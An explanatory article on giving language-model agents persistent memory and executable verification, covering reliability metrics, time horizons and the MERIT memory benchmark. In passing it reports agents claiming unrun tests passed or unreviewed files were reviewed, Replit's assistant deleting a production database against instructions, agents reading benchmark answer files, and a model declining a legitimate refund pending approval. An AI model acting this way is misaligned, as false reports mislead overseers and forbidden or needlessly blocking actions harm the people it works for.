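# Adding persistent memory and verification to language-model agents: how it is done, whether it makes them reliable, and whether it is enough for general intelligence

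## What a language model lacks as an agent, and the two proposed additions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, picks one action after another to complete a task. It can search the web, edit files, run commands or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Developers use agents for programming, customer support and office work. Their main problem is unreliability. An agent that completes a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow, and a long task has many steps where it can make a mistake.

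Many researchers and companies want to fix this by adding two things outside the model. Persistent memory carries information from one session into later ones. Executable verification checks the agent's work by running something, such as a program's test suite, whose result does not depend on a model's assessment of the work. Some proponents also see such additions as a route to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.

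### The predictor and the loop around it

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given all the earlier ones. Software then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces essays, programs and plans by repeating this process. Two runs from the same beginning can diverge because a text often has more than one reasonable continuation. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I went to the", which could reasonably continue with "market" or "beach".

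The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers normally don't change the weights after training, so a conversation leaves no trace in them. Any information about the current task that the model is to use must be in the context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at one time. In January 2024, the windows of common models ranged from about 2,000 to about 200,000 tokens, according to a table in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). A bigger window is not a memory, because a system can have a very long window and still begin every session with nothing from earlier ones, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*. Sumers and colleagues call language models "stateless" because they keep nothing between calls. A chat seems continuous only because software sends the whole transcript back to the model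 each time.

An agent puts this next-token predictor in a loop. The software around the model, which most engineers call the scaffold or the harness, assembles a text from the user's instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues the text. If the continuation is a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or the budget runs out. Both proposed additions normally go into the scaffold and leave the model unchanged.

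It is still unclear how much of an agent's ability to finish long tasks comes from the scaffold. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 preprints and found that the scaffold often sets the limit on this ability, but they also say that the literature lacks a controlled comparison to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

### One week on one repository

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates the lack of memory with a debugging assistant that works on the same codebase for a week. Suppose that on Friday a team asks a coding agent to stop a nightly data import from timing out. The agent raises the number of database connections, the build crashes, the team reverts the change and the session ends. On Monday somebody opens a new session with the same ticket. The context window holds the ticket and the code but nothing about Friday. The agent rereads the documentation,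 works out the directory layout again and raises the number of database connections again. Because the weights are the same and the text in the window is nearly the same, the model again gives this fix a high probability.

Most agents work this way by design. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the usual agent as one that resets after each task and discards what it observed, which tool results it trusted and which approaches it abandoned. They also note that because of the reset, a mistake from last week cannot influence the agent today.

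Suppose that on Wednesday the same agent writes a function for a new date format and reports that the tests pass. It never ran them, and the function fails with an error whenever it is called. The model generated the report the same way it generated the code, one likely token after another, and a claim of success is likely to follow a patch that looks finished. Unless the scaffold runs the code and puts the output into the context window, nothing in the loop checks the report against what the code does.

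According to Chen and colleagues, one typical failure of agents on long tasks is declaring a half-finished job done. The closest figure for coding agents comes from a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). In 68% of runs, agents skipped files they had been told to review, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

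Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems step by step. In 72% of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because a language model did the annotation. The runs lacked a step that compared the agent's belief with the evidence already in the record and changed course when the two disagreed.

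### How small errors add up

People who argue for either addition often begin by calculating how the chance of an error grows with the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time therefore completes ten steps without error in 0.95^10, or about 60%, of its attempts.

| Chance that one step is right | All of 10 steps | All of 50 steps | All of 100 steps |
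|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

By the same formula, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% moves the point at which the chance of a faultless run drops below one half from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes more generally that gains which look marginal on a single step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

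Toby Ord proposed a continuous-time version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent runs a constant risk of fatal error for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it must keep to tasks about a third as long, since ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5 is about 0.32.

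Real agents break the formula's assumptions that the steps are independent, that every step has the same chance of success, and that any error ruins the run.

Errors at different steps are not independent, and this can make long runs either more or less reliable than p^n predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, leaving only execution, and found that models err more often when the context window contains their own earlier errors. This makes long runs less reliable than p^n predicts. Larger models showed the effect too, but letting a model reason at length before answering reduced it.

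Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at Postman, a developer-software company, found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*. They had 19 models carry out sequences of requests to simulated web services. On chains of 20 subtasks, the models passed 33 percentage points more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks would imply. Part of that gap may come from the test's design. The designers kept the links between subtasks sparse, and successful runs on the longest chains typically took 14 calls, so fewer than 20 things had to go right. The failures were also spread unevenly along the chain. On chains that at least one model passed, 77% of failing runs had brought the data into the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

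Ord has also changed his mind about the half-life. By 2026 he thought an agent's risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) contains an objection to that reading as well. Success rates across many tasks mix easy tasks with hard ones, so they can show a falling risk even if the risk within each task stays constant. Distinguishing between these explanations requires repeated runs of the same task.

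The case for checking depends more on recovery than on any of this. Wang and colleagues replace the formula with a small model in which a run is clean, carries a hidden error, or has failed permanently. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never removes errors, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance at each step of finding and removing its error, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but in general a system can tolerate frequent mistakes if it removes them before they do harm.

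For these reasons, p^n is a baseline but a poor forecast. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. They point to Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending business over very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop it rarely escaped. The collapses showed no clear link to a full context window, so it would be wrong to attribute them all to a lack of room for memories.

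### The two additions

Persistent memory is information that outlasts a session and that the scaffold later brings back into the context window. It may be a log of past attempts, a list of facts about the project or a library of tested procedures. Du describes it with two linked rules. The agent's next action depends on its current input, its goals and what it reads from memory. The new contents of memory depend on the old contents and on what the agent has just seen, done and received in return. On Friday the scaffold would save a note that more connections crashed the build, and on Monday it would place that note beside the ticket. Ding and colleagues report that proponents expect memory to reduce repeated work, fit the agent's behaviour to a particular user or codebase, and let the agent adapt over time without any change to the weights. But since new contents depend on old ones under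 Du's second rule, one wrong entry can mislead the agent for a long time.

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an agent's work. Executable verification uses only verifiers that can be run, such as a compiler, a test suite, a proof checker or a simulator. On Wednesday the scaffold would run the tests itself, whatever the agent reported, and put the error message into the context window. Proponents claim that users then no longer depend on the agent's own account of its success, and that the agent learns of an error while it can still correct it, a possibility that p^n leaves out.

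Neither addition can replace the other. An agent that ran tests but had no memory would spend time on the connection fix again on Monday, dropping it only after seeing it fail. If it had memory but ran no tests, it would record on Wednesday that the date function works, and every later session would start from that false record.

Both proposals took their present form between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues supplied a vocabulary for agent memory in a framework called CoALA. They borrowed from cognitive architectures, an older line of AI programs modelled on human problem solving, and separated an agent's working memory from its long-term memories of events, facts and procedures. In the same year, Packer and colleagues built MemGPT, a system based on the way operating systems move data between a computer's small fast memory and its large slow disk. MemGPT lets the model issue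 commands that move text between the context window and outside storage. In a test that required little except recall of earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% of questions correctly when it had a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when MemGPT let it search the full record.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest case for outside verifiers. It argues that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, and should propose candidate plans to sound external critics. Its evidence, which includes the finding that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could run without error and reach the goal, is dated because current models are far stronger. But the case for verifiers doesn't depend on those scores, because a plan approved by a sound checker is correct in the respects the checker tests,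 even if the model that wrote it is unreliable.

Memory has since moved into products. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) records that MemGPT became Letta, a platform for building agents. Du says, without giving a count, that memory stores in production normally combine several kinds of storage. Ding and colleagues observe that agents usually reset, but the two claims need not conflict, since Du is describing only agents that have a memory. Automatic checking seems less established. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

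The practical question is whether these additions make agents reliable, meaning that the agents succeed consistently across repeated runs and changed conditions rather than only scoring higher on average. A larger question is whether a next-token predictor with both additions would be enough for general intelligence. Sumers and colleagues presented their framework as outlining a path toward it. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an undated essay from the early years of ChatGPT, argues instead that memory attached from outside will not be enough and that long-term memory must become part of the network and its training.

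## How to measure whether an agent has become more reliable

An agent's average success rate can rise even as the agent becomes less reliable. Suppose a team gives its coding agent a memory, and the average success rate on a hundred test tasks rises from 70% to 80%. The old agent may have solved the same 70 tasks on every attempt and failed the other 30 every time, while the new one solves each of the hundred in eight attempts out of ten. The team could learn which tasks to give the old agent, but the new one might fail at any of them. If the team ran each task eight times, the new agent would succeed every time on only about 17 tasks, compared with 70 for the old one.

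### Repeated runs of the same task

An average over single runs hides this difference, so the team has to run each task several times. Two measures summarise the results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If runs of a task succeed independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent runs, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is 99.999999%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is about 43%. Pass@8 is the useful measure for a programmer who can look through eight attempts and keep a good one. An airline whose agent answers refund requests unattended should look at pass^8, because eight customers with the same claim should all get the right answer.

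When tasks differ in difficulty, the team should estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. An agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43%, if it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, to 90%, if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Raising the overall average to the eighth power always gives the lowest of these values. With c successes in n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, four successes in five runs give an estimated pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs of each task.

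### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeated runs under identical conditions measure only part of what users want from a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents the most developed scheme for measuring the rest. It derives twelve metrics, in four groups, from the way aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

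Consistency concerns repeated runs. For outcome consistency, the evaluator computes the success rate p̂ of each task over its runs and averages over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Scores are comparable only at the same number of runs, because a small number of runs can agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20 over five runs instead of zero. Scores from the preprint are not comparable with the published ones because an error in the preprint's formula gave a task zero whenever its runs disagreed, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

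Two further metrics measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run and whether it takes them in the same order. Another measures how much its costs vary. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

Robustness concerns changed conditions. The evaluator breaks some tool calls on purpose, with timeouts or server errors for example, and compares accuracy with and without the faults:

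R_fault = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

Similar ratios measure the effect of rewording instructions and of changing data formats or field names. None of these tests involves an attacker. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics and benchmarks, adds adversarial robustness, which is resistance to attacks such as prompt injection, where someone instructs the agent to carry out an unauthorised task.

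For predictability, the agent finishes a task and then states how confident it is that it succeeded. Writing c for that confidence and y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), the Brier score in this scheme is

P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The score combines calibration (whether the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence) with discrimination (whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right). A well-calibrated agent may still state the same confidence on every task, in which case users can't use its confidence to decide which results to check.

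The safety score is one minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks on which the agent broke a rule, and the average severity of the worst breach on those tasks. Severity matters because two equally accurate agents can do very different amounts of harm when they fail. One might put a file in the wrong folder, while another deletes a production database, as Replit's coding assistant did despite instructions forbidding it.

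Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent average. They instead require, as a separate hard constraint, that safety not decline. An agent can also break rules and still get a high safety score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 0.962 on the customer-service test described below, although it broke a rule on about 6% of tasks.

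### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and a program compares the final answer with a key. They used only the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, and the test compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Every agent ran each task five times, and further runs used paraphrased instructions, altered formats and injected faults.

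They found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the accuracy scores in the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The table shows results for three models on τ-bench. Its figures come from the tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

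| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Fault robustness | Brier score | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 | 0.380 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 1.000 | 0.695 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.89 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by 0.034. With only 26 tasks, one task going from a three-to-two split to full agreement raises consistency by 0.037, so the overall rise is too small to mean much.

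The problem is clearer on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an accuracy of 62.8%, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an outcome consistency of 0.60 for the agent with that accuracy. By the formula, a score of 0.60 over five runs means the runs disagreed on between 40% and 60% of the tasks. On those tasks, the result of one GPT-5.5 run would have been a poor predictor of the next.

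Consistency has to be considered alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on GAIA, at 12.9%, ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Fault robustness has the same weakness. Claude 3 Haiku gets a perfect score because faults don't reduce its accuracy, which is only 20.5%. Even poor agents start with high scores on these measures, which leaves little room for improvement and probably explains part of the gap between the trends in accuracy and reliability.

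The Brier score has the opposite problem, because accuracy alone can raise it. An agent that always gave its average success rate as its confidence would score 0.837 at GPT-5.5's accuracy and 0.761 at GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.5 scores barely above this baseline, and GPT-5.2 scores below it. Rabanser and colleagues report that all the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, though the newer Claude models were somewhat better. Across the 15 models, calibration has improved noticeably, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models do worse than earlier ones.

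Most models handled faults well, but the test may have been mild. It injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, and the published pseudocode then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent. Paraphrasing revealed larger differences between the models. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under faults, but the share they kept under paraphrasing ranged from 66% to 100%. The paraphrases imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

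The study also found that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a task. Differences in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, complicate comparisons of consistency. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults, so part of their variation may be ordinary sampling. The study also used one scaffold per benchmark, and another could give different results. This is the main limitation for a reader interested in memory and verification, since both are normally part of the scaffold.

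Rabanser and colleagues argue that even a highly capable agent's reliability needs measuring unless its accuracy is perfect, which would make it consistent by definition. Of two agents with the same imperfect accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which a team can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. The argument applies to all the models they tested, since none averaged above 80% accuracy.

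The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker includes no newer models, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes likely to fail. It records how long skilled people need for each task, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of success probability against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way and is always shorter.

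METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could do tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. Later models have much longer horizons, but the fourfold difference shows how much the required success rate matters. Assuming a constant risk of failure per minute, as Ord does, would predict 19 minutes at 80%, which is fairly close to METR's estimate.

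A user who needs 99% would have to accept far shorter tasks. METR's type of curve, a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. A fourfold gap between the two horizons corresponds to b = 1, and then the 99% horizon is h/99, or 36 seconds for a one-hour h. Ord's model gives 52 seconds. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because it extrapolates a fitted curve to a region where a few faulty tasks would swamp the agent's own errors.

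Time horizons also average over tasks. At its 50% horizon, an agent may always solve the same half of the tasks, or it may solve each task on half of its attempts, and only the first agent would be consistent. The estimates also depend on how METR counts runs in which the agent cheated. Still, comparing the 50% and 80% horizons is useful for judging additions such as tests or a memory. If an addition lengthens the 80% horizon by a larger proportion than the 50% horizon, it has extended the range in which the agent is fairly dependable by more than a general rise in ability would.

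### Crediting a gain to memory or verification

To find out whether an addition caused an improvement, a team has to compare the agent with and without it and keep everything else the same, including the model version, tasks, tools and instructions. If the team upgrades the model in the same month it adds memory, the comparison can't separate the two effects. The cleanest way to test both memory and verification is to compare four versions of the agent: one with neither, one with memory only, one with verification only and one with both. The fourth version is necessary because each addition may strengthen or weaken the other's effect, so the combined gain may differ from the sum of the separate gains.

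The team should write down what counts as a failure before it starts measuring. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, say that anyone claiming reliability needs to define failure, describe the operating conditions and document the evidence. They would count a correct answer reached through an unauthorised action as a failure, and a justified refusal to answer as a success. Rabanser and colleagues agree that agents will eventually need such formal definitions, but think the field should start measuring before it has them. Defining failure is easier for a single team because it knows its own tasks and can decide for itself what counts.

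The final grade must come from a check that the agent doesn't use while it works. If the same test suite guides the agent's corrections and decides whether it succeeded, the result shows only that the agent can satisfy that suite. The grader and the test environment also need an audit. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers and look up copies of the benchmark online. A missing software component also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. The first two faults raise accuracy, and the third makes an agent look consistent because it fails the same way each time. Memory could make a leak worse, since an agent that finds an answer in one run can save it for the next.

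Metrics such as pass^k assume that every run of a task starts under the same conditions, but an agent with persistent memory can read in its second run what it wrote in the first. The team can restore the same copy of the memory before every run, which measures how much that particular memory helps. Or it can run a whole sequence of tasks starting from an empty memory, and repeat this several times, counting each complete sequence as one observation. This measures whether the agent improves with experience, which is also the subject of Continual Learning Bench, one of the benchmarks listed by Snorkel AI. In both cases, the tasks used to build the memory must not reappear in the test, unless the team wants to study recurring tasks.

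The versions also need equal compute. An agent with a verifier often gets another attempt when its work fails, so it may use three times as many tokens as the agent without one. The plain agent should then get three times its usual token budget, to use for longer reasoning or for several attempts and a majority vote. For an agent with memory, the budget should include the tokens used to write and search the records. Otherwise researchers may credit the memory or verifier with a gain that more compute alone would have produced.

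A difference between the two versions can still be due to chance. The team should average the runs of each task, take the difference between the versions on that task, and calculate a confidence interval from these differences. Pairing removes most of the effect of some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the average gain over 100 tasks is 6 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 30/√100 = 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 12. With 26 tasks, as in the cleaned τ-bench, the same figures would give an interval from about −6 to 18, so the addition could be harmful. More runs per task reduce the noise within each task, but they can't make up for having few tasks. For pass^k or outcome consistency, the team can bootstrap an interval by drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of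 each task together, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times.

Besides the average gain, the team should report pass^k, the results under paraphrases and faults, and the number of tasks that got worse. Adding memory or verification can raise the average while breaking tasks the agent used to solve every time, as in the example of the hundred tasks.

The result applies only to the configuration the team tested. Pan and colleagues require teams to document and retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, and in their view each update that a self-changing system keeps counts as a new version. An agent with a growing memory changes in this sense every time it saves something. Retesting after every note would be impractical, so a team has to choose how often to repeat the comparison, each time using the agent's current memory.

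## Building the memory: what to store and how to bring it back

Before a team can compare an agent with and without memory, it has to decide what to store and how to retrieve it. In every design, the scaffold stores information during or after a session. In a later session, it retrieves part of that information and puts it in the context window, where the model may or may not use it to choose an action.

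Suppose a shop's support agent agrees on 2 June to refund $40 of the price of a damaged lamp once the shop has inspected it. On 9 June the customer sends photographs of more damage, and the agent raises the refund to $55. On 16 June the customer writes that the inspection is over and asks for the agreed refund. Each conversation is a separate session, and the order database holds neither amount. To succeed, the agent must call the refund tool with $55.

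### Writing, storing, retrieving and using

Later sessions can use only what the scaffold saved earlier. Du recommends dropping small talk, putting names, dates and amounts in a standard form, merging overlapping entries, and labelling each record with its time, source and task. The scaffold can follow a fixed rule, such as saving a summary every twenty turns, or let the model issue the memory commands itself, as MemGPT does. Agentic Memory, a 2026 system that Du describes, trains the model by reinforcement learning to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard. It beat other memory systems on five benchmarks, but the training is expensive, and the trained model could discard something important.

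How an agent stores its memories limits what it can look up later. People can easily read and correct plain text files. An index that searches by similarity of meaning can handle millions of records but loses the relations between them. A database can list every failed call to one service in the past week, if someone designed its tables for such queries. An agent can also store code and rerun it later.

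The user's latest message often makes a poor search query. For example, the answer to "Why did that crash?" may be in a log from two sessions ago that shares no words with the question. The scaffold can have the model rewrite the question before searching, or it can search with several phrasings and combine the results. The size of each record also matters, because a search over single sentences returns fragments of an explanation, while a search over whole sessions returns the useful line along with pages of irrelevant text.

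The model may overlook the right record even when it is in the context window. Models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near the beginning or end, so retrieving too much can make the agent miss what it needs.

### Five designs and one changed refund

The simplest design, full replay, copies the transcripts of all past sessions into the context window in order. On 16 June the model reads about the $40, then about the increase to $55, then the new request. The order shows which amount is current, and nobody had to guess in advance what would matter. The drawback is that the history grows with every session. If each session adds L tokens, the agent starts session n with (n − 1)L tokens of history, and over N sessions it loads N(N − 1)L/2. At 2,000 tokens a session, the hundredth session starts with 198,000 tokens of history, and the hundred sessions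 together load 9.9 million. The actual total is higher because the scaffold resends the history with every model call within a session.

Retrieval by similarity keeps the context small. The scaffold splits the past into records, and an embedding model turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The scaffold does the same with the current request, q, and compares it with each record, m, by their cosine similarity:

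similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

It then puts the k most similar records into the window. On 16 June, the records for $40 and $55 are about the same customer, lamp and refund, so their similarity scores are close and either may come first. The model probably receives both, but unless the records are dated, it can't determine which amount replaced the other.

Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a town with 25 characters, added time to the ranking. According to Du, it scores each record by a weighted sum of recency (which decays exponentially), similarity to the request, and an importance rating that the model assigns. Suppose recency is 0.9 to the power of the record's age in days. The $55 record, a week old, gets 0.48 and the $40 record gets 0.23, which would normally be enough to put the right amount first. But a three-month-old delivery address that is still correct gets almost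 zero.

A rolling summary is a short text that the model rewrites after each session from the old summary and the new transcript. After the 2 June session it mentions a $40 refund, and after the 9 June session a competent rewrite replaces that amount with $55, so the agent sees only one amount. However, the model has to predict which details will matter, and repeated rewriting can lose rare ones.

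A fact store holds entries with a name and a value. On 2 June, a program or a language model extracts "agreed refund for this order: $40" from the conversation. On 9 June, it finds the same entry and overwrites the value with $55, so on 16 June the store contains only the new amount. This works if the extractor recognises that both conversations concern the same entry. If it files the new amount under "compensation for scratches", both amounts survive. If it misses the change, the store still holds $40, with no sign that the amount has changed. Overwriting also removes the history, which the shop may need if the customer disputes the refund, so it makes sense to keep the transcripts too.

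A hybrid system reads the fact store and also searches past sessions by similarity for anything the extractor missed. In the lamp case, the fact store returns $55 and the search returns the conversation about $40, so the agent again has to choose between two amounts.

### Testing the designs with MERIT

Most earlier tests of memory asked a system questions about past conversations. Doing well on these tests doesn't guarantee that a system will act well. Du reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, one such test, got only 40–60% on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones.

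In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested all five designs, judging them by what the agents did. Their benchmark, MERIT, has customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks arranged in sequences of four to six sessions. In one session, a simulated user establishes a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. In a later session, the agent needs that fact to complete a task, and a program checks whether the simulated database ends up in the right state. Other sessions can be completed without facts from earlier ones, and they show whether the agent can do the work at all.

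Such a test doesn't measure memory if the agent can find the fact without it. When MERIT generates a task, it automatically checks that the needed value appears in neither the later session's inputs nor the initial database. In early runs, some agents also passed the later task without using memory, because they had issued the refund as soon as the user mentioned it and it already existed. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the database changes from the wrong state to the right one during the session under test.

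Easy tasks need one fact from an earlier session, and medium tasks need several. In hard tasks, a fact has since changed and the agent must use the latest value, as with the lamp.

The study contains 23,440 scored episodes, each a single session, and cost $42.57 in fees. Without memory, agents succeeded on 0% of the dependent tasks in the pilot, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, and on 0–5% of the hard ones in the larger experiment that followed. The pilot agent without memory succeeded 83–100% of the time on tasks that needed nothing from the past. Every design raised success on the easy dependent tasks by at least 55 percentage points, but the designs differed far more on the hard ones. In the table, the success rates are ranges over the three domains in the pilot, and the costs are for easy customer-support tasks.

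| Design | What the agent would read about the lamp | Success on changed facts | Cost per session, US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Neither amount | 0.00 | 0.046 |
| Full replay | $40, then $55, in order | 0.95–1.00 | 0.126 |
| Similarity retrieval | Probably both, in no reliable order | 0.35–0.70 | 0.073 |
| Rolling summary | $55, if the summariser kept it | 0.70–1.00 | 0.095 |
| Fact store | $55, if the extractor caught the change | 0.75–1.00 | 0.066 |
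| Hybrid | $55 from the store, perhaps both from the search | 0.50–0.80 | 0.111 |

Similarity retrieval had scored at least 0.90 on easy tasks in every domain, and the search still worked on the hard ones. It retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them, or 55%. In the transcripts, agents faced with an old and a new value sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. The true rate of use is probably somewhat above 55%, because the measuring program searched the agent's commands for the exact value and missed some that the agent had reformatted. The retrieved records had no timestamps to show which value was newer. MERIT did not test the simple remedy of adding dates, so its result is stronger evidence against undated retrieval than against retrieval in general.

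Results for retrieval were also unstable, so a team could easily misjudge it from a single test. With GPT-4.1 mini, three runs of the hard customer-support tasks with different random seeds gave success rates of 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 0.90 with retrieval in two domains and 0.30 in the third. Across the three models in the larger experiment, the summary scored between 0.80 and 1.00 and the fact store between 0.70 and 1.00. The newer Claude Sonnet 5, which Mishra and Mishra tried only on hard customer-support tasks, scored 0.75 with retrieval and 1.00 with either the summary or the fact store.

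The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone on changed facts in all three domains. Its results also worsened the most when Mishra and Mishra planted outdated records in the memory. On tasks that needed several unchanged facts, however, it appears to have matched the fact store in customer support and beaten it in the other two domains, probably because its search found facts the extractor had missed, as a hybrid is meant to do.

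How well a team implements a memory design can matter more than which design it picks. Mishra and Mishra's first summary method, which simply cut off old text, scored 0.00, 0.15 and 0.00 on the hard tasks in the three domains. When a language model wrote the summary instead, the scores rose to 1.00, 0.70 and 1.00. But in IT operations, replacing the fact store's hand-written extraction rules with a general-purpose language model lowered its score on the medium tasks from 1.00 to 0.40.

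Cost is rarely the deciding factor at this scale. The fact store added 0.02 cents to an easy customer-support session and raised success from 0.00 to 1.00, so it pays for itself if a completed task is worth more than 0.02 cents. Full replay gave the least extra success per extra dollar, and the best design in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much. MERIT's histories are only a few sessions long, and the gap should widen with longer ones.

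For facts that change, such as addresses, settings and agreed amounts, these results support using a fact store or a summary rewritten by a model. Retrieval suits large collections of records that stay valid. Full replay is reasonable while the history is short. It is also a useful control, because if an agent fails with every transcript in its context, a different store won't fix the problem. On the medium customer-support tasks, GPT-4.1 mini with full replay succeeded only 60% of the time, although it had every fact.

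Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.75 on the hard refund tasks with full replay, failed for a different reason. It quoted the revised amount correctly but declined to pay without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the increase was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claims. Many shops would want this caution, since a fraudster could also persuade an agent to raise a refund from $40 to $55 over two conversations. MERIT counts the refusal as a failure, so scores can be compared between models only relative to each model's own result with full replay.

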